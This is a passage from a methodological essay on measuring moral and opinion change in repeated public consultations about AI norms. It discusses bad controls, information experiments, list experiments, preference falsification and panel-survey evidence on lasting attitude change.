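The simplest way to tell is to ask about beliefs in every round. The best questions are ones that evidence could settle, such as YouGov's *Do you think AI will be able to solve math problems* (2026), which is about problems that the best human mathematicians can't solve. Paying for correct answers may discourage people from using a factual question to express approval or dislike. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues paid for correct answers in a survey of 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy, reported in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (2026). Only 24% of the control group knew that language models work by prediction, so many people's beliefs about AI could still change a lot as they learn more.

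In the invented consultation, agreement that an AI system should help with a legal request it thinks is bad for the user rose from 54% to 60%. Suppose the organisers had also asked how often AI systems misjudge what is good for users:

| Belief | Share of people, first round | Share of people, second round | Agreement, both rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| They often misjudge it | 40% | 60% | 72% |
| They rarely misjudge it | 60% | 40% | 42% |

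Agreement did not change among doubters or non-doubters. The whole six-point rise in overall agreement came from a 20-point increase in the share of doubters, who are 30 points more likely to agree.

That conclusion would be wrong if people's values had changed first. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 people came to care more about making their own choices, and then talked themselves into believing that AI systems are bad judges. At first 84 of the 200 agreed with the statement (42%), and afterwards 144 did (72%). The table would look the same, but adjusting for beliefs would remove a real change in values. Statisticians call a variable like belief here a bad control, because it is partly a result of the thing they want to measure.

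Comparing only people who share a belief is most likely to hide a change in values when the "belief" is already an opinion about policy. In *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025), 93.4% of people who thought current regulation was not strict enough supported legal requirements for AI, compared with 72.9% of those who thought it too strict. An organiser who compared only people with the same view of current regulation would miss much of any change in how strictly people want AI regulated.

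Adjusting for beliefs can also remove too little of their effect. People answer belief questions inconsistently, as they do moral ones, so some doubters end up in the wrong group. The part of the effect that remains then looks like a change in values.

### "If it were shown to be safe"

A conditional question asks people to assume a fact and then say what they would want. The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace* describes a study by Simon Friis and James Riley in which 2,357 US adults rated a selection from 940 occupations. They first considered AI as it is now, then imagined AI that did the job better and at lower cost than people. Support for automation rose from 30% of occupations to 58%. A few occupations, including clergy, childcare workers and therapists, stayed off limits.

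Much of the resistance therefore seems to depend on what people think AI can do. But 42% of occupations still lacked support, many more than the "small subset" that the researchers consider morally off limits. A conditional question fixes only the beliefs it mentions, so some of the remaining opposition may come from beliefs about unemployment that better and cheaper AI would not change.

People who answer both versions may also change their rating because the second question seems to invite it. Randomly assigning each person to one version avoids this. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), respondents imagined that they worked at a company whose AI model had subjective experience. The researchers told one group that there were safeguards against the model suffering, told another that there were none, and told a third nothing about safeguards. All three groups then rated how strongly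 they supported or opposed the project, so the researchers could compare them without asking anyone to answer twice. Even with random assignment, people may not accept what they are asked to assume, or may picture a different product from the one they know.

Another approach is to ask about principles that should hold whatever the facts are. In *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026) found that 26.5% of Americans agreed that creating AI is wrong "regardless of the potential benefits", while 49.5% disagreed. News of a medical breakthrough shouldn't affect this answer. But the statement sets aside only benefits, so agreement could still rise because people expect more harm. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) measures principled opposition to autonomous weapons with statements, for example that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without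 human control. According to the paper, measuring opposition that depends on consequences would need separate questions that vary factors such as performance and civilian harm.

The most useful conditional question for tracking values may be one that asks for people's switching point, the level at which they would change their answer. Chan and Kurtis (2026), in *Moral Repugnance and Artificial Intelligence*, registered an experiment that asks how much better an AI system would have to be before people let it make decisions such as those of a judge. A consultation could ask how likely serious harm would have to be before a chatbot should refuse to help. If people name the same figure in both rounds but change their view of the rule, their factual beliefs have probably changed. If the average figure falls from 20% to 15%, they may have come to give harm more weight, or freedom less. The figure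 can't show which, because it measures only the ratio between the two weights. Many people also find probabilities hard to judge.

### Giving some people new information

In an information experiment, researchers give a random group some facts and compare their answers with those of people who didn't see the facts. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) showed some of their 2,142 US participants a text about AI's environmental benefits and others a text about its energy use. Participants gave all their answers on scales from −100 to 100.

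| Text | Belief that AI will help the environment | Support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits | +20.5 | −4.2 |
| Energy use | −29.4 | +5.4 |

Both texts changed beliefs about five times as much as they changed support for regulation, and the 4.2-point fall in support was not statistically significant. We should expect this if the environment is only one of several things people consider when they think about regulation. The text about energy use also lowered people's expectations of AI's effect on humanity by 10.5 points. Some of the 5.4-point rise in support may have come from other beliefs, so even the modest link between environmental beliefs and support for regulation could be overestimated.

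Learning new facts sometimes has no effect on policy views. *Rage Against the Machine?* (Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia, 2024) cites experiments by Baobao Zhang in which information about automation changed people's beliefs about the risk but not the policies they wanted. In other cases the effect depends on what people believed beforehand. Golin and Rauh told workers how likely people in their occupation were to lose their jobs. This changed the taxes and handouts the workers preferred, mainly among those who had underestimated the risk. That pattern is good evidence that beliefs were responsible, because the information was worse news for those workers than for the others.

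Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2024) found that the same information about automation moved policy preferences in opposite directions, depending on people's earlier beliefs. The average effect can therefore be zero even when many people have changed their minds, so organisers should ask about beliefs both before and after giving the information.

The information people receive also has to be factual if a shift is to count as a change in factual beliefs. Battiston and colleagues had people read fictitious political statements that combined predictions about jobs with policy promises. The pessimistic statement raised demand for government intervention by 6.7 percentage points, and the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. These shifts show that political messages can change opinions, but the promises may have contributed as much as the predictions.

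### Learning by using AI

Using AI can change beliefs too. In July 2023, Haslberger and colleagues asked 1,041 British adults with ChatGPT accounts to do three work tasks, and encouraged a random half to use ChatGPT. The encouraged group became more positive about AI and less inclined to support government limits on it. Yotam Margalit and Shir Raviv ran an experiment with more than 1,500 workers, described in King's College London's *Study points to opportunity for governments to work with public*. But in that experiment, having an algorithm as a boss affected job satisfaction and performance without changing views on using AI in public policy, while factual information did change those views.

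The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for stricter AI rules, found that people who knew more about current AI capabilities were more likely to support strong regulation, so greater familiarity doesn't always go with more permissive views. This is a correlation, and it may arise because worried people read more about AI. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the median estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe rose from 50% to 70% after a talk and discussion at Harvard, with smaller shifts among people who already knew the topic. The study had no control group, and people who choose to attend such an event are unlikely to be typical. Still, a shift this large after one evening suggests that such beliefs could easily change between consultation rounds.

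Experts' beliefs may be harder to change. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), short readings had no significant effect on AI experts' beliefs. Experts who never wanted anyone to build AI with general, human-like abilities also held different technical beliefs from those who wanted it built as fast as possible. Their technical beliefs may have led them to these positions, or the positions may have made some technical claims easier to believe.

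### From an experiment to a trend

An experiment can help with the problem of bad controls, because chance decides who gets the information and people's values don't. Suppose the organisers of the invented consultation show evidence of AI systems' mistakes to a random 1,000 people and nothing to another 1,000. The evidence raises the share of doubters by 25 points and agreement with the statement by 5 points:

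**effect of the belief = 5 / 25 = 0.20**

**expected shift from changing beliefs = 20 × 0.20 = 4 points**

Comparing doubters with everyone else attributes all six points to beliefs, while the experiment attributes only four of them to beliefs. This difference suggests that doubters also differ from other people in their values. The other two points could come from a change in values, from beliefs nobody asked about, or from any of the other terms in the sum.

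The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% interval from about 0.5 to 7.5 points. It also assumes that the evidence affected agreement only through this one belief, and that the belief has the same effect when people get it from the news.

*Beliefs about AI Exposure and the Demand for Redistribution* reports an information experiment run in the fifteenth round of a Japanese panel. This lets researchers use members' earlier answers, but anyone who receives the information is no longer typical of the public. A consultation should therefore leave those people out of its trend, or run the experiment after the main questions and only on people it won't survey again.

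### Asking people what changed their minds

People often don't know why their answers changed, so asking them directly, though easier, is unreliable. When Battiston and colleagues asked people to explain their views on government intervention, those who had read the pessimistic statement were 12.1 points more likely to mention job losses. This was nearly twice the statement's effect on demand for intervention. Some people may have wanted intervention anyway and taken a reason from the statement.

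Graham and Coppock (2021), in *Asking About Attitude Change*, tested questions of the form "Does this make you more or less likely to support him?" One question was about Tony Cornish, a little-known Republican politician accused of sexual harassment. Eighty-seven percent of Democrats said the accusation made them less likely to support him, while 57% of Republicans said it made no difference. But when the researchers randomly showed or withheld the accusation, seeing it had almost no effect on Democrats' support but lowered Republicans' support by two points on a seven-point scale. Democrats were already unlikely to vote for him and used a question about change to say so, which Graham and Coppock call response substitution.

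They propose a counterfactual format instead. The researcher mentions the information, asks for the person's current view, and then asks how they would have answered if they had not known it. The difference between the two answers is the person's own estimate of the information's effect. In 20 comparisons with randomised experiments, the usual question gave the wrong direction 12 times and the counterfactual format 3 times. The counterfactual estimate still differed significantly from the experimental result in 6 of the 20. In the Cornish case, it showed a fall of about one point among Republicans, half the true effect.

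A consultation could ask whether people have heard about chatbots giving bad advice, then whether they agree with the statement about legal requests, and finally how they would have answered if they had not heard about the bad advice. In a panel, the organisers could compare this last answer with the person's answer in the first round. A large gap would mean that the person has misjudged their old view or that something else has also changed their mind.

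### Facts and the death penalty

In 1972 the US Supreme Court justice Thurgood Marshall argued that Americans would reject the death penalty if they knew the facts about it. Austin Sarat and Neil Vidmar tested this in 1976 by giving some people in Massachusetts that information. Support fell, but less among people who believed in retribution. This makes sense, because someone who thinks murderers deserve to die has little reason to care whether executions deter others. A shift that follows learning also may not last. Robert Bohm later found that university courses on the death penalty changed students' opinions, but that a few years later the students had largely returned to their earlier views.

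Factual beliefs can also change without changing policy preferences. In Gallup's polls, the share of Americans who thought the death penalty deterred murder fell from 62% in 1985 to 35% in 2004, yet about 70% supported it in both years. Many supporters probably had other reasons, although some other change could have offset the effect of declining belief in deterrence.

In a 1979 experiment, Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper showed supporters and opponents of the death penalty the same two studies, one suggesting that it deterred murder and one suggesting that it didn't. Each side found the study that agreed with it more convincing. This is motivated reasoning, in which people's values influence what they believe, which makes beliefs a bad control. Both sides also reported becoming more extreme, but this finding is weaker because Graham and Coppock have shown that people's own reports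 of how their attitudes changed are unreliable.

On AI, people seem fairly open to unwelcome information so far. In the experiment by Battiston and colleagues, the positive and negative statements each had more effect on people who had started out with the opposite view. This could change if AI becomes a more partisan issue. An organiser could test for motivated reasoning by having a random half of participants write about why freedom matters to them before answering the factual questions. If their answers differ from those of the other half, values are influencing beliefs.

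### Can facts and values be separated at all?

Dividing a preference into a belief and a value assumes that people can describe the facts without judging them. David Hume observed that no "ought" follows from an "is" alone, and R. M. Hare argued that even a word like "cruel" has a descriptive part that we can separate from the condemnation. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) applies a similar view to AI, warning designers against confusing facts with values. It proposes a logic that relates ethical principles to factual circumstances while keeping the two distinct.

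Bernard Williams called words like "cruel" thick concepts, because they describe and evaluate at once. John McDowell doubted that anyone could pick out the descriptive part without understanding the moral outlook behind it. If he was right, someone who saw nothing wrong with cruelty might learn a list of cruel acts but not know how to extend it to new ones. "Harm" and "deception" may be thick concepts too. If a chatbot recommends its developer's product and doesn't mention a cheaper rival, two people can know exactly what it did and still disagree about whether it deceived the user.

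Moral judgement affects how people use even words that seem purely factual. In an experiment that Joshua Knobe published in 2003, a company chairman started a profitable programme, knowing it would affect the environment but not caring. When the effect was harmful, 82% of people said he had harmed the environment intentionally. When it was beneficial, only 23% said he had helped it intentionally, although his knowledge and motives were the same.

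These are good reasons not to ask how often chatbots "deceive" people and treat the answer as a belief. If the figure rises, people may have seen more misleading replies or adopted a stricter standard of honesty. Without settling the philosophical dispute, a consultation can ask how often a chatbot leaves out a cheaper product, and separately show people a few fully described replies and ask which are deceptive. A change in answers to the first question is a change in belief, while a change in answers to the second, if the descriptions stay the same, is a change in how people apply the concept, which may well reflect their values.

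This works only for consequences that the organisers thought to describe. Choosing which to include is partly a moral decision, and someone who thinks the worst harm is a loss of dignity may not find that harm listed. When beliefs don't fully explain a shift, it is therefore more accurate to report the remainder as "not explained by the beliefs we measured" than as a change in values.

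## Could people think the same but feel freer, or less free, to say it?

Saying that an AI system should help someone make a bad decision can sound callous. Suppose that in both rounds of the invented consultation, 60% of people privately think an AI system should help with a legal request it thinks is bad for the user. In the first round, one in ten of them would rather not admit it, so 54% agree. By the second, saying so has become respectable, everyone answers honestly, and agreement is 60%. Of the six terms in the sum, this greater openness fits best under method, because it changes how private views turn into recorded answers, even though the organisers did nothing differently.

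Social desirability is the tendency to give answers in surveys and interviews that one expects others to approve of. People sometimes do this without noticing. Preference falsification is knowingly stating a public view that differs from one's private view because of social pressure. It happens at work, among friends and in politics, as well as in surveys. Someone who keeps quiet at work about wanting permissive chatbots may still say so on an anonymous website.

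Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020), in *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias*, argue that people distort an answer only when four conditions hold. They have someone in mind whose reaction matters, such as the interviewer or the sponsor. They think this person could find out or guess their answer, and they think they know which answer this person prefers. They also expect a different answer to have bad consequences for them, even if only embarrassment. People can also distort answers to protect their own view of themselves. Bursztyn, Haaland and colleagues (2025), in *The Social Desirability Atlas*, point out that hiding answers from researchers doesn't help people who would rather not admit something to themselves.

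### Constant and changing bias

Like any other bias, concealment doesn't affect a trend if it lowers agreement by the same number of points in both rounds. In the example above, the bias goes from −6 points to zero, which creates the whole rise. The bias can also change slightly when the same share of people who agree hide their view in each round. If one in ten of them always hides it, a private rise from 60% to 70% will appear as a rise from 54% to 63%.

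Candour could change slowly, as an opinion becomes more respectable, or very fast. *Sparks and prairie fires* (Kuran, 1989) proposes a theory of sudden change to explain why the French, Russian and Iranian revolutions surprised almost everyone, including their leaders. In this model, people deciding what to say in public weigh their reputation against their integrity. Supporting a side is better for their reputation when more people already support it, but saying something they don't believe is uncomfortable. Each person therefore has a threshold, the level of visible support at which they will start to say what they think.

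In a hypothetical example, ten engineers all privately want chatbots to be more permissive, but that view is unpopular at their company. One says so regardless. Two will speak up once they think two colleagues have, and the other seven are waiting for three, four, five, six, seven, eight and nine respectively. With only one person speaking, nobody joins in. Then a false rumour spreads that a second engineer has spoken up. The two who were waiting for this speak, which makes three, so the next one speaks, and so on until all ten have. Stated support has risen from 10% to 100% because perceived support rose from one person to two, though nobody's private view has changed.

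Private views can also change without any public sign. In one of Kuran's examples, a fifth of the population privately wants a complete change of government, yet everyone still publicly supports the existing one. In a laboratory experiment, Duffy and Lafky found that the opinion the majority expressed depended on how much conforming paid compared with speaking truthfully. This supports the trade-off in Kuran's model.

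A consultation could itself start this process by publishing its first-round results, because people who learn that 54% agree with them may feel freer to say so. Elections can have a similar effect. *Modelling conditionally respected social norms* (Ross and Wang, 2025) cites evidence that people with nativist opinions learned from Donald Trump's first victory that more people shared their views than they had thought.

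There are two reasons to apply the theory to surveys with caution. Kuran defines a private preference as the position someone would take in a secret ballot, and an anonymous questionnaire is closer to a ballot than to a public meeting. A cascade should therefore affect public debate more than survey results. The theory can also explain almost any sudden shift after the event, because nobody observed the private views beforehand, so organisers who suspect a change in candour need to measure it.

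### Ways to get more honest answers

The simplest step is to let people answer without an interviewer. Bursztyn and colleagues describe an experiment during Norway's 2019 local elections that randomly assigned people to a phone or web survey and checked their answers against official records. By phone, 4.2% falsely claimed to have voted, compared with 2.8% on the web. The difference is small, and switching between phone and web can also change who answers.

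A list experiment hides each person's answer even from the researchers. To run one, the organisers could show 500 people four uncontroversial statements about AI and ask only how many they agree with. Another 500 would see the same four statements plus the one about legal requests. If the averages are 1.9 and 2.5, the difference of 0.6 means about 60% agree with the added statement. People reveal their own view only if they agree with all five statements or none, so the four should include some that most people accept and some that most people reject.

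This privacy makes the estimate much less precise:

**margin of error = 1.96 × SD × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)**

SD is the standard deviation of the number of statements people agree with, and n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the two groups. If the SD is 1, the margin with 500 people per group is 12.4 points in a single round and 17.5 points for a change between rounds. A six-point shift would usually go undetected. To have an 80% chance of detecting it, the organisers would need about 8,700 people per group in each round. A double list experiment shows everyone two lists and adds the sensitive statement to one of them, which roughly halves the variance.

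In the randomised response technique, each person privately flips a coin. If it lands heads, they answer truthfully, and if it lands tails, they say "agree" whatever they think. Half the sample therefore agrees automatically, and the organisers can work back to the true share:

**true share = (observed share − 0.5) / 0.5**

If 80% say "agree", the true share who agree is 60%. The table compares the methods for results near 60%, assuming 1,000 people in each round and a standard deviation of 1 for the lists.

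| Method | Margin of error for a change between rounds | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 4.3 points | People may hide their view |
| Randomised response | 7.0 points | People may ignore the coin |
| Double list experiment | about 12 points | People may miscount |
| List experiment | 17.5 points | People may miscount |

Randomised response depends on people saying "agree" when the coin toss requires it. If one in ten of those people refuses, the observed share falls to 75% and the estimate to 50%. Bursztyn and colleagues report that the technique performs poorly in many studies that could check the answers against the truth. They found only two studies that checked list experiments against records for each person. In both, the list was less accurate than a direct question. In one, on tax evasion by Ugandan firms, the list raised the false-positive rate from about 5% to 18%,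 apparently because people misunderstood the task.

Organisers can also ask people what others think. Bursztyn and colleagues describe studies that asked some participants how many people would say they agreed with a policy, and others how many would truly agree. A large gap between the two estimates would suggest that people are hiding their views, although participants can be wrong about what others think. Ross and Wang distinguish such mistakes, called pluralistic ignorance, from preference falsification, in which people conceal their own view.

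Blair and colleagues reviewed 30 years of list experiments and found that the bias in direct questions was typically under 10 points, and close to zero on some topics. They calculate that with 1,000 people, a list experiment gives a better estimate than a direct question only if the bias is larger than about 5.5 points. For a list experiment to give a better estimate of the trend between two rounds of that size, the bias would have to change by about 8 points. Most consultations should therefore keep asking directly and use indirect methods only for a few statements that people might be embarrassed to answer.

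### Did Americans hide their opposition to gay rights?

Support for same-sex marriage in the United States grew so fast that some critics wondered whether opponents had stopped admitting their views. Jeffrey Lax, Justin Phillips and Alissa Stollwerk tested this with a list experiment in a 2013 national survey and found no social desirability bias overall (*Are Survey Respondents Lying about Their Support for Same-Sex Marriage?*). Collins reports in *Do Americans Really Support Same-Sex Marriage?* that the 1,878 participants' answers implied about 60% support, slightly more than when researchers asked directly.

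*The Size of the LGBT Population and the Magnitude of Antigay Sentiment* (Coffman, Coffman and Ericson, 2017) found more concealment. In November 2012, the researchers surveyed 2,516 volunteers on Mechanical Turk, who were younger and more liberal than the country's population. Half answered sensitive questions directly and half through lists.

| View | Direct question | List estimate | Difference (standard error) |
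|---|---|---|---|
| Opposes legal same-sex marriage | 18.8% | 23.0% | +4.2 (3.2) |
| Would not be happy with a gay manager | 16.2% | 27.0% | +10.8 (3.8) |
| Does not think hiring discrimination should be illegal | 14.4% | 24.7% | +10.3 (3.3) |
| Thinks gay people can change their orientation | 22.2% | 15.2% | −7.0 (3.5) |

The differences for managers and hiring would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for the study's eight questions. Coffman and colleagues also tested the method on eight harmless statements, and seven showed no significant difference, so the lists probably weren't inflating every answer. The last row is harder to explain, because hidden prejudice would normally raise the list estimate.

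The two studies' results on marriage itself are compatible. The estimate of 4.2 points has a 95% interval from about −2 to 10, which includes zero. Lax and colleagues could easily have missed a moderate bias, since Blair and colleagues calculate that even 2,000 people are too few to reliably detect a bias of 10 points. Errors in opposite directions could also cancel out to give an overall result of zero, if some people conceal opposition from liberal friends and others conceal support from religious ones.

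The disagreement is mainly about other questions, and people may find it easier to be honest about a law than about their own discomfort. *Measuring the Sources of Taste Based Discrimination Using List Experiments*, by Listo, Muñoz and Sansone, also found that people in Chile understated their discomfort with gay people by 15 to 23 points, and most of all when asked about supervising gay employees.

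Support for same-sex marriage rose from around a third in less than two decades, and hidden opposition is too small to explain most of that rise. But some supporters may have hidden their views in the earlier years. If so, private opinion moved less than the polls suggest, and a list experiment from 2013 can't show how much less.

### Attitudes that people don't state

Another way to test candour is to measure attitudes without asking about them. In the Implicit Association Test, people sort words and pictures as fast as they can. Someone who sorts faster when "gay" shares a key with "bad" than when it shares one with "good" is scored as having a negative implicit attitude. This score is harder to fake than an answer to a question.

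Tessa Charlesworth and Mahzarin Banaji analysed more than 7 million tests of implicit and stated attitudes that Americans took on a public website between 2007 and 2020. Stated bias fell by 22% to 98% on all six topics they studied. Implicit bias, measured by how quickly people sort words and images, fell by 65% on sexuality and 26% on race, but hardly changed on age, disability or body weight. Greater politeness alone doesn't explain the changes on sexuality and race well, because it shouldn't affect sorting speeds much. It could explain more of the change in stated attitudes on age, disability and weight.

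That reasoning depends on what the test measures, which psychologists dispute. Bond (2022) notes in *Ascertaining True Attitudes in Survey Research* that the test has scientific and cultural critics, and that implicit and stated attitudes can move independently. One objection is that a person's score often changes between tests, with a retest correlation of only about 0.5, though this matters less for an average of millions of scores. A more serious objection for trends is that a quick association may reflect what someone has seen on television, not what they believe. Implicit bias against gay people could then fall because films portray them more kindly. The website's visitors are also volunteers, and the mix of people who volunteer can change.

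The test is also limited for studying AI norms because it could show whether people associate "chatbot" with "danger", but not whether they think a chatbot should respect a bad decision.

### What people hide about AI

People do seem to conceal some of their own AI use. Nguyen and Goto (2024), in *Unmasking academic cheating behavior in the artificial intelligence era*, surveyed 1,386 students at a Vietnamese university in May 2023. When asked directly, 9.6% said they had cheated with ChatGPT, compared with an estimated 23.7% in a list experiment. The 14-point gap has a standard error of 7 points, so its true size is very uncertain. For intending to cheat, both methods gave about 22%. The students had good reason to be more careful about admitting past cheating, because the university could expel them for it and had sent the survey invitations itself.

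Sehgal and colleagues asked 2,500 Prolific participants whether they had ever used AI to help complete a study. When asked directly, 11.3% said yes, and a double list experiment gave an estimate of 14.2%, which was not significantly different. Both methods may have understated AI use. Among the 408 weekly ChatGPT users whose records the researchers examined, 68% had used it on a study. About 63% of the survey sample also used ChatGPT weekly, so if they behaved like those 408 people, at least 43% of the sample had used AI on a study.

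Some participants may have forgotten using ChatGPT, since most of the 408 had used it on fewer than 2% of their studies. They may also not have counted a quick query as help. The list experiment may have failed to make people more open, so agreement between a list and a direct question doesn't prove that people answered honestly.

In a survey of 338 University of Chicago students, 60% said they used AI, but 90% believed the average student there did. The Hechinger Report explains that students may be understating their own use, overestimating everyone else's, or both. *Secret Use of Large Language Model (LLM)* (2024) reports that 62% of 180 surveyed users said they had hidden their use of a chatbot at some point.

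If the stigma around using AI fades, more people will admit to using it, and organisers who weight their sample by AI use will correct for a change in the sample that never happened. Statements about when it is acceptable to rely on AI may also gain support as people stop hiding their own use.

There is less evidence on whether people hide their views about AI rules. No published list experiment seems to have tested this, although party loyalty could give people a reason to do it. For example, a growing share of liberals told YouGov that they worried about AI ending humanity. They may have become more worried, or they may have learned that other liberals expect them to worry. An organiser could tell a random half of participants where their party's leaders stand, and randomly assign all participants to answer either alone or to an interviewer. If the information changes answers only when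 an interviewer is present, it has probably affected what people are willing to say more than what they think.

The organiser's name may also affect what people say. Blair and colleagues note that respondents may have the sponsor in mind, among other people, and cite randomised experiments in which an interviewer's race, gender or apparent religiosity affected answers. When Claude interviewed Anthropic's users about their hopes for AI, some may have been reluctant to criticise the company's product while talking to it. Others may have been franker than they would be with a person, because a chatbot can't visibly disapprove. No published experiment seems to have settled which effect is larger in consultations on AI norms.

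Organisers can measure the effect of a sponsor's name by showing it to a random half of participants at the start and to the rest at the end. With 500 people in each half, the margin of error is about 6 percentage points, half that of a list experiment of the same size. Organisers should also keep the privacy notice the same in every round. Bursztyn and colleagues warn that heavily emphasising anonymity can make people more guarded, because it suggests the questions are sensitive.

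### Is a change in what people will say a moral change?

What people are willing to say in public matters morally in its own right, although the discussion so far has treated it as a distorted copy of their real, private views. If someone who dislikes having a gay manager no longer dares to say so, the manager's working life may improve even though the dislike remains. Ross and Wang describe a broad consensus that people follow social norms partly because they expect others to follow them and to disapprove of those who don't. On this account, a norm consists largely of shared expectations, and it changes when those expectations do.

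People's private views may also change to match what they say. Ross and Wang note Kuran's later argument that people who keep stating a view they don't hold sometimes come to hold it, which removes the discomfort of pretending. *MeToo as a Revolutionary Cascade* similarly argues that movements like #MeToo, which opposes sexual harassment, change preferences and beliefs as well as revealing them. A change in what people are willing to say could therefore lead to a change in their values.

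These are good reasons to report a change in public norms as a finding, but not to call it value change until private views have changed too. A norm that rests on social pressure can collapse as quickly as the governments Kuran described, so it is a riskier basis for a rule that a developer wants to keep for years. The organisers can track public norms and private views by asking people for their own view and, separately, what they think most others would approve of. If only the second answer changes, the norm has probably changed ahead of private opinion.

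The difference between what people think and what they will say matters for chatbots because people mostly use them alone. Someone may publicly support a cautious default and resent it in private. A developer deciding whether a rule is publicly defensible should give weight to what people will say openly, but people's private views probably better predict whether they will want to turn the rule off.

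## What has lasting moral change looked like in long-running surveys?

In 1972, more than 40% of American adults supported a law against interracial marriage. Three decades later, so few did that the General Social Survey dropped the question. Kiley and Vaisey (2020) open *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data* with this example and ask how such a change happens. Long-running surveys have recorded several other lasting changes, and organisers can compare a new shift with them. If moral opinion has rarely moved by six points between two rounds, organisers who find a rise of that size need to look harder at other explanations, such as survey noise and framing effects.

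### Changing for good or changing back

Kiley and Vaisey compare two accounts of how people answer the same question over the years. In the active updating account, people adjust their previous answer when they encounter something new, and the change carries into later answers. In the settled dispositions account, each person has a baseline formed earlier in life. News or mood may push one answer away from that baseline, but their later answers tend to return to it.

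Suppose someone rates the statement about legal requests at 3 out of 7 in the first round and 5 in the second. Under active updating, our best guess for the third round is 5. Under settled dispositions it is 4, because both answers are equally good clues to the baseline. Kiley and Vaisey combine the two predictions in one equation:

**expected third answer = a + φ × β × second answer + (1 − φ) × β × first answer**

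β measures how well the earlier answers predict the third, and it is zero if people answer at random. The weight on the second answer is φ (phi). If φ is near 1, the first answer adds almost nothing to the prediction once we know the second, so people's changes have lasted. If φ is near 0.5, the two answers are about equally informative, and people have been moving around a baseline. The constant a absorbs any shift that everyone shares.

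Testing whether a change has lasted takes at least three survey rounds. With only two, a person who has changed their mind for good looks the same as one who will return to their earlier answer the next year, and a larger sample doesn't help.

Kiley and Vaisey applied the test to 183 questions from the General Social Survey's panels of 2006 to 2014, which interviewed people three times, about two years apart. They found no sign of updating for 75 questions, or about 40%, and for most questions φ was between 0.5 and 0.6. One question was whether a woman should be able to get a legal abortion after a rape. Of 2,259 people, 257 changed their answer between the first two interviews. If they were all moving around a baseline, about half, or 129, would have given the new answer again in the third interview, and 147 did.

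Kiley and Vaisey treat the surplus of 18 people, under 1% of the sample, as the evidence of lasting change. The number who changed for good is probably about twice that, because half of them would have been among the expected 129 anyway, but this is still under 2% of the sample.

Answers to all six questions about gay rights showed lasting change. During those years Barack Obama and other leading Democrats endorsed same-sex marriage, as did some Republicans. On a few other questions, such as whether most people can be trusted, only adults up to about 30 made lasting changes.

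In a second analysis in *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, Vaisey and Kiley (2021) compared the models using all three answers, whereas the first method had only tried to predict the third. They also analysed each panel separately, which gave 536 combinations of question and panel. Settled dispositions fitted better in 71% of them and active updating in 16%, with the rest inconclusive. Only three questions showed updating in every panel. They asked about reading a newspaper, going to a bar and having a gun at home, and none asked for a moral opinion. A gun stays in the house until someone gets rid of it, so it is reassuring that the method classed gun ownership as a lasting change.

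These results don't prove that adults' values are fixed. Response instability pulls φ towards 0.5 even when some people have really changed. The constant a is a bigger problem for anyone tracking a trend, because if everyone became slightly more permissive and stayed that way, a would absorb the whole shift and φ would not reflect it.

### How much people change

Four years is also a short time in which to observe people changing. Lersch (2023), in *Change in personal culture over the life course*, used six panels from five countries, some of which had followed people for decades, and fitted a separate linear trend for each person. Edelmann, Kiley and colleagues report in *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture* that this model fitted best for 297 of 428 questions, while a model of settled dispositions fitted best for 112. Lersch attributes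 the changes to experiences later in life, such as moving into a new social role, but did not measure those experiences directly.

Lersch found lasting change on most questions, but people moved by only about 0.07 standard deviations in ten years, so the disagreement is smaller than it looks. At that rate, the hypothetical rise from 54% to 60%, a shift of about 0.15 standard deviations, would take about two decades even if everyone moved in the same direction.

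Edelmann and colleagues argue that researchers have been asking the wrong question. In a large enough sample, over enough years, some people will have changed their minds about almost anything. It is more useful to ask how much of the lasting variation in answers comes from people changing during the study and how much from differences that were there at the start:

**share due to change = variation from lasting change / (variation from lasting change + variation from lasting differences between people)**

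Across 609 questions from seven surveys, the median share was 9.4%, and the highest was 26%. Questions about gender roles and civil liberties had some of the lowest shares. Shares tended to be highest for questions whose subject had itself changed, such as confidence in particular leaders, and for questions about people's own lives and finances.

Public opinion can move even when the share is low. If everyone moved by 0.15 standard deviations between two rounds, the shift would account for less than 1% of the variation in answers, because people differ from one another by far more than that. The measure helps explain why people disagree, but an organiser who wants to know whether the public has moved has to look at the average.

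### Changed minds and new people

Cohort replacement can also move the average. Suppose the adult population stays the same size and newcomers replace a share k of it between two rounds. Then:

**change in agreement = (1 − k) × change among people present in both rounds + k × (agreement among newcomers − agreement among those who left)**

If newcomers replace 2% of adults each year, and 75% of newcomers agree with the statement about legal requests compared with 35% of the people they replace, replacement raises agreement by 0.02 × 40, or 0.8 points a year. At that rate, a six-point rise would take seven and a half years. Even if every newcomer agreed and everyone they replaced had disagreed, agreement would rise by only two points a year. So if public agreement really rose by six points in a year, at least four of those points must have come from people who were already adults.

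Real figures are close to this example. *Is There Real Opinion Change?* (Smith, 1994) cites an analysis of 39 questions by James Davis, founder of the General Social Survey. Replacement moved the answers by an average of 13 points between 1972 and 1989, or just under 0.8 points a year.

Organisers can separate the two kinds of change without a panel by grouping respondents by year of birth and comparing, for instance, people born in the 1980s from one round to the next. Hout (2022), in *America's Liberal Social Climate and Trends*, did this for 283 measures from the General Social Survey between 1972 and 2018. Differences between cohorts were larger than changes within them for 195 of the measures.

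Americans became more accepting of premarital sex almost entirely because younger generations replaced older ones, while each generation largely kept its view. In the early 1970s, 62% of Americans born before 1915 thought it was always wrong, while 51% of those born around 1954 thought it was not wrong at all.

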